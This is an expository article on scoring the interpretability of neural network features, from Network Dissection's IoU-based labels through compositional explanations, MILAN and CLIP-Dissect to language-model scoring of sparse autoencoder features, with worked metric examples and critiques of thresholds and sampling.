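# How researchers have scored the interpretability of neural network features, from Network Dissection to automated scoring

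## What an interpretability score for a single feature compares

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings. A training procedure adjusts those settings automatically until the network does its task well, so the finished program comes with no explanation of what its parts do. Interpretability researchers try to supply one. A common approach is to divide the network into small pieces, find out what makes each piece active, such as wheels or legal text, and describe it in words.

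A neural network has far too many features for people to check by eye. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented machine-written explanations of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and most of them were poor. Researchers therefore want an interpretability score, a number that measures how well a feature can be understood or how good a proposed explanation of it is.

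### Activations, channels and tokens

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. Every neuron produces one number, its activation, for a given input. A high activation means the neuron responds strongly to that input.

Most of the classic networks that process images are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filter at many positions across the image. In AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, the first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels and applied every four pixels (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*). The output of one filter is called a channel. For each image, a channel produces a grid of activations, the activation map, which shows where the image matches the filter's pattern. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in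 Deep Scene CNNs*, worked with the same architecture, whose fifth layer has 256 channels, each with a map of 13 by 13, or 169 numbers per image.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In examples from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), "Ubuntu" becomes "Ub" and "untu", and "doorknob" becomes "do", "ork" and "nob". Each token has its own activation, so researchers who want one number for a longer phrase have to choose how to calculate it. Huang and colleagues use the highest activation among the phrase's tokens.

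### Why researchers moved beyond neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to interpret, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

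Researchers introduced the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the activations of the first, to recover those combinations and so obtain pieces with one meaning each. It rewrites the activations of a layer as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x is the list of the layer's activations on one input, and b is a fixed offset. Each d is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the layer's neurons, and the f in front of it is how much of that pattern the input contains, which is never negative. Training pushes the sum toward x and most of the f values to zero. The full set of directions, called the dictionary, usually has more directions than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues started with 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 directions.

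The word "feature" means any single number that researchers read out of a network and interpret as one thing, whether it comes from a neuron, a channel, a direction or a sparse autoencoder. "Unit" is narrower and means a neuron or channel in the network's own architecture.

The interpretability of a sparse autoencoder's features has to be measured separately, because the training objective rewards only close reconstruction and sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that meeting this objective is different from recovering an intended structure. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for one easily measured quantity that would show whether their autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory.

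### Two lists, a rule and a sample

Nearly all interpretability scores for a single feature compare a list of the feature's activations with a list of where a concept is present in the same inputs. A rule turns the two lists into one number, and researchers must choose which inputs to include. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 earlier studies, on images and on text, into one framework of this kind, called NeuronEval.

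*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical current example. For each feature, the sample holds up to 50 excerpts on which the feature is active, from weakly to strongly, and 50 random excerpts on which it is inactive. One language model, the explainer, first writes a one-sentence description of the feature from excerpts in a separate set of articles. A second model, the scorer, is given only the description and an excerpt, and predicts whether the feature is active. Those predictions form the second list, and the rule is the AUC, defined below. The study also has a harder version that changes only the sample, using inactive excerpts that activate a different feature with a similar direction. A vague description is much less likely to score well in this version.

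The second list can come from people who outline objects in photographs, crowd workers who vote on each picture, a language model's guesses, or the instructions given to a model that generates new examples. Each entry may stand for a pixel, a token or a whole input.

When the second list comes from a description, the score depends on both the feature and the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that this matters more for sparse autoencoders than for neurons. A neuron is part of the model, so a bad score suggests that the description is wrong. A sparse autoencoder's feature is a learned approximation, so a bad score may mean either that the description is wrong or that the feature fails to respond where it should.

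### Three questions about a feature

Some scores measure how well a feature matches a known concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, they found the label that best overlapped with the regions where the channel was active. Researchers can compare the resulting scores across networks. However, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a channel that matches an understandable concept will score badly if nobody labelled that concept.

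An interpretability score can measure how well someone predicts a feature's activations from a description of it. This needs no inventory of concepts, since the description can be any phrase. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, to be tested on examples not used to write it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied such a test to sparse autoencoders, using a language model both to write the descriptions and to predict activations from them. The score therefore depends partly on how well that model does both tasks.

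Some scores compare a feature's strongest examples with one another to see whether they look alike. Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 60 image segments that most activated a unit, asked them to name the common theme, and had them mark the segments that did not fit. In other tests, people see a group of strongly activating inputs and judge whether a new input resembles them, without having to put the resemblance into words.

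The same feature can score well on one of these questions and badly on a closely related one. Tian and colleagues gave a language model 15 text examples that activated a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to explain these failures. Human raters, who did not know which texts were generated, judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

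### Six animals and one neuron

The rules for comparing the two lists differ in which mistakes they can detect. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six photographs, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active only on the first three. Of the four candidate descriptions, "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal", the correct one is "pet".

Recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that fit the description. "Dog" fits two of the three photographs that activate the neuron, so its recall is 0.67. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. Both dog photographs activate the neuron, so the precision of "dog" is 1. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both activate the feature and fit the description, divided by the number that do either or both. For "dog", this is two out of three,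 or 0.67.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Balanced accuracy | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

The first three columns of numbers come from Oikarinen and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from the same six photographs. Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, because a description that fits everything covers every active input. Precision has the opposite weakness and gives "dog" and "cat" the same score as "pet". Only "pet" gets a perfect score under IoU or F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

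The same thing happens with text. A 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI on describing features automatically gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall.

The table omits plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which description and feature agree, because it can mislead when a feature is rarely active. Most sparse autoencoder features are inactive nearly all the time, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns against relying on accuracy in that situation. If a feature is active on one input in a thousand, a scorer that always answers "inactive" is right 99.9% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive inputs. It also helps when most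 inputs are active. EleutherAI tested descriptions on 50 active and 20 inactive examples, where a scorer that always answers "active" would reach 71% plain accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits predictions that come in degrees. If every active input is paired with every inactive one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the active input has the higher predicted value, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. When the predictions are yes or no, as with the six animals, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

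Pearson correlation keeps the degrees in both lists. With a for the activations, c for the predicted values and a bar for a mean, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²)

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the two lists rise and fall together. "Animal" has no correlation in the table because it fits all six photographs, so its list never varies and the correlation is undefined. Cunningham and colleagues scored their features this way. A feature that their language model described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one described as responding to "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

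All of these numbers depend on the sample. "Animal" loses precision only because the sample includes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo; on the first three photographs alone it would be as precise as "pet". Huang and colleagues show how easily a sample can hide an imprecise description in practice. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and the description reads "year 2000 and 2001". A test that gave both years equal weight would find a precision of 0.5. But suppose the test uses the five excerpts that activate the neuron most and five random ones. If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that the test includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. With "2001" in one excerpt out of 10,000, the error about "2001" would show up in about one test in 2,000, and in the rest the description could get a perfect score.

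### Precision and recall trade places between papers

The definitions above treat the feature's activity as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. One can also treat the concept as the truth and the feature as its detector. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the choice is arbitrary and that reversing it swaps precision and recall. Balanced accuracy and AUC each have two versions for the same reason.

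From here on, recall always starts from the feature's active inputs and precision from the inputs that fit the description, whatever the original paper calls them. Huang and colleagues define both words this way. Zhou and colleagues use "precision" for the percentage of a unit's 60 strongest images that fit the concept, which is recall here. Gale and colleagues do the same, so a unit has a precision of 0.83 if 50 of its 60 images show lamps. What Gale and colleagues call recall, or hit rate, is the share of all images of a class on which the unit's activation exceeds a threshold, which is precision here. The "sensitivity" of Tian and colleagues is also a form of precision, but it uses resemblance to the feature's active examples instead of a description.

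Gale and colleagues compared several measures on units in AlexNet and found that the score based on the 60 strongest images made units look far more selective than they were. Even the most selective units failed to respond to many images of their supposed object, responded to many images of other things, or both. A score of 0.83 for lamps describes only the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly, and the unit may not respond to most of the other lamps in the collection.

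## Network Dissection: scoring a unit by its overlap with labelled image regions

People matched units to concepts by eye before anyone automated the process. Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and asked what the images had in common. The researchers were comparing two networks with the same architecture, one trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object and the other to sort Places photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets. They wanted to know whether the scene network had also learned to recognise objects, although its training photographs had no object labels.

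The workers saw only the part of each image to which the unit responded. To find the size of that part, the researchers covered one small patch of an image at a time, in about 5,000 positions, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. Workers named the theme in their own words, then placed it in one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers also showed them three images that did not activate the unit along with the 60, and a worker had to mark all three as misfits before submitting an answer.

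In each layer, about 60% of units met the researchers' standard that more than 75% of the images fit the theme. In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, but 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects.

This procedure needs new workers for every new network, and networks soon became much larger. ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer journal version of the Network Dissection paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues concluded that human evaluation could not keep up with this growth. Their method needs people only once, to label a collection of images. A program then compares every unit of any convolutional network with those labels.

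### From activation map to label

Bau and colleagues merged five image collections into one called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". Its labels cover 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

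The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Most labels are applied pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of 11 common colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The program scores a unit in five steps:

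1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position of its activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, blending neighbouring values to fill the gaps, and mark every pixel that reaches the threshold. The marked pixels form the unit's mask.
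4. For every concept, calculate the IoU between the masks and the labelled regions over the whole collection.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

With M for the mask in one image, L for the region labelled with the concept, and vertical bars for a number of pixels, the score is

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The program adds up the overlaps and the unions across images before it divides. A unit that outlines lamps perfectly in one photograph but responds to something else in many others gets a low score for lamps, because every stray pixel enlarges the union. The sums leave out images with no label from the concept's category. Most of the photographs have no texture labels, for instance, so including them would count a "striped" unit's response to a striped shirt as a mistake.

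In AlexNet's fifth layer, each map has 169 positions, so a 0.5% mask covers less than one position per image on average.

Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects. Ten units that detect airplanes add one to the count. Researchers still use IoU. For example, *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) applies it to logical combinations of concepts.

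### What an IoU of 0.04 means

The cut-off of 0.04 looks very lenient. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben calls it surprisingly low, objects that Bau and colleagues do not justify it, and points out that even their best examples reach only about 0.3. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues display some of the clearest units from three networks. The highest IoU there is 0.293, for a unit in ResNet-152 that responds to trains. The two units chosen to illustrate houses in VGG-16 each score 0.07.

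Part of the reason for these low numbers is the fixed size of the mask. Two regions can overlap by no more than the area of the smaller one, and their union is at least as large as the bigger one. If the mask covers a share m of the pixels and the concept covers a share c, then

highest possible IoU = min(m, c) / max(m, c)

If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels (m = 0.5%), its IoU with a concept that covers 5% of them is at most 0.005 / 0.05, or 0.1, which it reaches only when the entire mask lies on the concept. If the concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, the IoU cannot reach 0.04.

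The same definition also determines what share of the mask must lie on the concept for the unit to pass. This share, measured in pixels, is recall as defined earlier, because it is a fraction of the area where the unit is active. Papers that treat the unit as a detector of the concept call this share precision.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
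|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | impossible |

The score therefore favours concepts whose total area is close to that of the mask. A unit that is active only on sky may get no label because the sky is much larger than the mask. A unit can also count as a detector of a smaller object even when 92% of its mask lies outside that object.

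These figures assume that the mask covers 0.5% of the area of the images in the sum. It covers roughly that share of the whole collection, but the sum for each concept includes only images with labels from the same category. Suppose images with texture labels make up a tenth of the collection and a unit is active only in those images. Its mask would cover 5% of their area, and a texture that also covered 5% could reach an IoU of 1.

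The assumption is safe for colours because nearly every image has colour labels. All the pixels are divided among 11 colours, so the average colour covers 9.1% of them, and a unit's IoU with it can be at most 0.055. No unit can count as a detector for a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, however closely its activations match that colour.

Even after this calculation, Freiesleben's objection still holds for small concepts, where a unit needs little overlap to pass. A unit is still unlikely to pass by chance for any one concept. A randomly placed mask would have an expected IoU below 0.005 with a concept of any size, so the cut-off is at least eight times the chance level. However, the program picks the best match from a long list of concepts, which makes a chance match more likely, especially for rare concepts with few labelled pixels. An IoU just above 0.04 is good evidence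 that a unit is associated with a concept, but weak evidence that it detects the concept.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) doubled the mask to the top 1% of activations and kept the cut-off at 4%. Under the same assumption, a concept can then cover up to 25% of the pixels and still pass.

### Whether people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues tested their labels on an AlexNet trained on Places, whose units people had already described. They first excluded the units whose human descriptions did not convince other raters. For each remaining unit, new raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and voted on whether a given word or phrase described most of the patches. The phrase came from either a person or Network Dissection, and the raters did not know which.

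| Layer | Units with a convincing human description | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (first) | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 (last) | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels do best in the last layer, conv5, where many units respond to objects. Even there, Zhou and colleagues report in the journal version, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for units that respond to objects but only 39% for units that respond to textures. Raters accepted 96% of human descriptions of the same texture units.

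Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to their vocabulary, which had too few colours and textures to describe most of those units well. A unit can only get a label from that vocabulary. One conv4 unit that people described as "windows" received the texture label "chequered", and another described as "horizontal lines" received "crosswalk". Zhou and colleagues add that Broden has no label for the corner of a room, and that a unit responding only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap too little with "chair" to count as a detector.

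The size of the mask may also have contributed. Of the 57 conv1 units in the test, 36 respond to colours, which have the lowest ceilings of any category. Raters accepted 44% of the automatic labels for these units and 92% of the human ones, although Broden has a colour label for every pixel.

Later researchers found ways to avoid labelling images by hand. In their 2020 revision, Bau and colleagues used a second network to outline 1,825 concepts in any photograph. This makes the vocabulary easier to extend but introduces errors, because the second network's outlines of objects have an average IoU of only 23.4% with human ones. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels units with CLIP-Dissect, a method that needs no labelled images but still chooses from a list of words. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses the name "Network Dissection" for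 a different task, sorting neurons that already have labels into broader categories.

The human test covered only units that people could already describe, so raters never judged the labels that Network Dissection gave to units people found meaningless. Raters also saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so they could notice patches that did not fit the label, but they could not tell how often the unit failed to respond to other images that did fit it.

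### Responses below the threshold

The mask keeps only the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations. Zhou and colleagues chose this strict threshold to bring out the specific concepts to which a unit responds most strongly. They also tested masks that kept between 0.25% and 4% of activations. With larger masks, more units receive general labels such as colours and textures. For example, one unit matches paintings under the strict threshold and another matches horses, but both are labelled as detectors of the colour brown when the mask is larger.

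A shift of this kind is expected, because the size of a unit's mask limits how high its IoU with a concept can be. For a colour that covers 9.1% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.055 when the mask covers 0.5% and 0.44 when it covers 4%. For an object that covers 0.5%, the same change in the mask lowers the highest possible IoU from 1 to 0.125. A unit's label therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the unit. "Horse" and "brown" may both be accurate labels for the same unit, "horse" for its strongest responses and "brown" for a wider range.

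Gale and colleagues used whole photographs to test 49 units, from three networks, that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, with IoUs between 0.04 and 0.17. They ran 100,000 ImageNet photographs through the networks, including 300 from the classes "school bus", "trolleybus" and "minibus", and looked at the 100 photographs that activated each unit most. For every unit, at most 58 of those 100 photographs were of buses.

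In VGG-16, the units with a higher IoU also had more buses among the 100 photographs that activated them most strongly. The two units with an IoU of 0.15 had 45 and 53 buses, and the two with an IoU of 0.04 had 12 and 8. This pattern did not hold in GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, where the unit with the highest IoU, 0.11, had no buses and the unit with 58 buses had an IoU of 0.08.

Gale and colleagues conclude that these units are not object detectors. Their test can wrongly count a photograph against a unit, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, and a street scene labelled as something else may well contain a bus. But a few unlabelled buses are unlikely to explain why a unit's top 100 photographs include none labelled as a bus.

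In the 2020 revision by Bau and colleagues, one unit in VGG-16 had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes. But a threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, even though the network had been trained only on scenes.

These findings are compatible because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how rare airplanes are. If the unit is equally accurate on both groups, it responds to 85.6% of the airplane photographs and 14.4% of the others. Since the others are 499 times as numerous, only about one in 85 of the photographs above the threshold would belong to an airplane class. Gale and colleagues found the same pattern in AlexNet, where the most selective unit by one of their measures responds to monarch butterflies. At the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs that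 activate the unit don't show monarchs.

### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues also used their score to test whether single units are worth interpreting. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units. If so, most directions correspond to meaningful concepts, and a unit is just one direction among many. But if training aligns concepts with individual units, a random combination should be harder to interpret than a single unit.

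To separate these hypotheses, Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places. At each position, these units produce a list of 256 activations, f(x). The researchers multiplied this list by a random rotation matrix Q to get a new list, r = Qf(x), whose entries are each a weighted sum of all the original activations.

The rotation loses no information. If Q is the rotation, r the rotated activations and g the rest of the network, then g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation and continues as before, so the network gives exactly the same answers. The number of unique detectors nevertheless fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if concepts lay in most directions. When the researchers rotated the units gradually, larger rotations left fewer unique detectors.

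In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and again found a large drop in interpretability in both. They also retrained the later layers of AlexNet from scratch to check whether a network could learn from rotated activations without having the rotation undone. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

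In the journal version, the images that most activated a rotated combination looked highly consistent for some concepts, such as heads, so people looking at those images might have missed the difference. Only the IoU over the whole collection showed that the combination matched the concept less well than the best original unit did.

The experiment is strong evidence that some directions are more interpretable than others. It does not show that units are the best directions, because a random rotation mixes all 256 units and provides little evidence about carefully chosen directions. The 80% figure is the drop in the number of concepts that clear the cut-off, not in the average match. A unit just above 0.04 falls below the cut-off after losing only a little overlap, so the count can fall much more than the average match does.

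### Comparing networks

Bau and colleagues ranked networks by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The journal version adds DenseNet in second place. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, which the researchers attribute to scenes containing many objects.

The training task also affected which concepts a network's units detected. Bau and colleagues examined networks trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or to predict the sounds that go with a video. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since its input contained no colour.

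Batch normalisation, which rescales activations to speed up training, significantly reduced the number of unique detectors in AlexNet, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its activations freely during training. Starting the training from different random settings made little difference to the number of unique detectors.

Bau and colleagues use these comparisons to answer the objection that the 0.04 cut-off is arbitrary. They reply that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors in every network, but the relative orderings remain stable. This defends the rankings well, because they do not depend on any particular unit deserving its label. It does not support claims about single units, such as the bus detectors that Gale and colleagues tested.

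The ranking also depends on the decision to count different concepts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour large networks, which have more units and so more chances to match a concept. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first instead of ResNet. Freiesleben notes that only a small fraction of ResNet's units match any concept with an IoU above 0.04, and that as many as 37 of them match "airplane".

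Counting each concept once may also put networks trained on ImageNet at a disadvantage. ImageNet has many animal classes, and in 2014 crowd workers found 15 units for dogs in the last convolutional stage of the network trained on it. If all 15 matched "dog" best, they would add only one unique detector to the network's total.

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of size directly by widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and simplifying the layers after it. The new network had many more unique detectors, although its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. The researchers could not tell whether AlexNet was unable to separate more concepts or whether no more concepts would help it classify scenes.

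## From a fixed list of concepts to free-text descriptions of image units

Network Dissection gives each unit one label from a fixed list. But a network may spread a concept over several units, a unit may respond to several concepts, and the list may lack the right word. Later methods deal with these cases, but most also change the score, which introduces new biases.

### Combining units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, started from a concept and looked for the units that represent it together. For each concept, they trained one weight w per unit in the layer. With m equal to 1 inside a unit's mask and 0 outside it, the combination marks every position where

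w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ > 0

They calculated the IoU between these positions and the labelled regions on images held back from training. In AlexNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. It did worse mostly on concepts that had few training images or whose objects filled less than 1% of the image.

Network Dissection found few object detectors in networks trained without human labels. But combining units raised the scores of such networks five- to sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained on labelled images. Networks trained without labels may therefore represent more concepts than examining single units reveals.

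Fong and Vedaldi fit the weights of each combination to the concept's labels, so a high score shows that someone can extract the concept from the layer. The network itself may never use that combination. They also compute IoU only on images that contain the concept, so a combination that marks dogs correctly gets the same score even if it also marks sofas in photographs without dogs.

### Combining concepts

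Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, went back to single units and combined the concepts instead. Their descriptions are formulas built with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The score is still the IoU, now between the unit's mask and the pixels that satisfy the formula. With 1,105 concepts there are far too many formulas to test, so they used a beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates:

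1. Calculate the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using each of the connectives.
3. Calculate the IoU of the new formulas and again keep the ten best.
4. Repeat up to a maximum length and return the best formula found.

In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection would label one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula that lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields matches the same unit with an IoU of 0.17.

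Some of this rise is automatic. A search that allows longer formulas still includes the shorter ones, so the best score can't fall. A low score is also easy to raise by adding a concept with OR. The pixels the concept adds inside the unit's mask increase the overlap and leave the union unchanged, while those outside the mask enlarge the union. If the current IoU is s, the new concept raises it whenever more than s / (1 + s) of the added pixels lie inside the mask. At an IoU of 0.059 that threshold is 5.6%, so a concept can improve the score even if 94% of the pixels it adds lie outside the mask.

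Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 units and judged 31% of them polysemantic. Of the other 88, 28 seemed to respond to a visual pattern that had no label of its own. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that responds to vertical rails, but a person has to look at the images to work that out.

They also checked whether units with higher scores were associated with better performance. The image network tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated units with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31). In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. In this second network, the units that simple formulas described best had learned crude shortcuts, such as responding to particular verbs that often appear in contradictions.

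Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, objected to judging formulas by the same number that the search maximises. They proposed a different one:

Detection Accuracy = images where the unit's mask touches the described region / images that contain such a region

Detection Accuracy is a form of precision as defined earlier. If concepts A and B never appear in the same image, the Detection Accuracy of "A OR B" is a weighted average of the scores for A and B, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. In four networks, a three-concept formula scored higher than the single label on IoU for at least 99.8% of units, and on Detection Accuracy for between 43% and 61%.

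Detection Accuracy worked less well for choosing formulas. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to pick from the ten best candidates, 438 of 512 units got a single concept, and the scores tracked the network's accuracy less closely than before. One overlapping pixel counts as a detection, and a unit isn't penalized for responding elsewhere. A unit whose mask touched most images could therefore score well on any concept large enough that the mask was likely to overlap it.

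### Weaker activations

All of these methods use only the top 0.5% of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a three-concept formula for each range.

The average IoU was 0.27 for the weakest range and 0.09 for the strongest, but the higher score does not show that the weakest activations are better explained. For 93% of the ResNet-18 units examined, the formula for the weakest range was a default one such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the method produced the same kind of formula on untrained networks. The likely reason is again mask size. Weak activations and common colours both cover much of each image, so they overlap regardless of what the unit responds to.

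Considering all the ranges also changes how many units look polysemantic. When La Rosa and colleagues required a unit's formulas for all five ranges to be related, about 85% of 128 units failed, although they caution that this judgement is subjective. One unit's formulas involved windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

### Descriptions without outlined regions

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list of concepts with a model that writes captions. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 images that most activate a unit, with the active regions marked. To train it, they showed people such sets of regions and asked what the regions had in common, collecting three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units from seven networks. With E for the marked regions, MILAN chooses the description d with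 the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high if people would be likely to describe these regions as d. The second penalizes phrases that people use for many different units, and λ, set to 0.2, controls the strength of the penalty.

Hernandez and colleagues compared each method's output with human descriptions using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. On four networks left out of training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and compositional explanations between 0.01 and 0.03. Compositional explanations almost always beat single labels on IoU, but they scored lowest on this measure, partly because the formulas are long and use a smaller vocabulary. MILAN's mistakes were often vague descriptions, such as "similar color patterns" for a unit that a person had summed up as "sea life".

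Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did without human descriptions as well. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which can rate how well any text fits any image. The inputs are a collection of unlabelled images and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. For each unit, the method averages the activation map of every image into one number, ranks the images, and picks the word t with the highest value of

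Σ log(1 + wᵢ(p(t | xᵢ) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

Here p(t | xᵢ) is the probability CLIP assigns to word t for image xᵢ, and p(t) measures how well the word fits the images that most strongly activate all the units in the layer. The weight wᵢ falls from 0.998 for the image that most strongly activates the unit to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for the rest, so the label depends on 100 images. Averaging the map discards where in the image the unit responded.

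Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the final layer of a classifier, where the correct label for each unit is the name of the class it stands for. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the list, the method labelled 95% of a ResNet-50's output units correctly. Replacing the formula with plain cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers align, reduced this to 16%. The test is easier than labelling a hidden unit, because the list always contains the right answer and training has tied each unit to one class. Oikarinen and Weng also rated the labels of 500 randomly chosen units and judged 65.5% of them a good match.

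The labels also reflect CLIP's associations. With a collection of images that contained no dogs, the method still named the right breed for 46 of 118 output units that detect dog breeds. It could similarly label a hidden unit with a concept that appears in none of the images.

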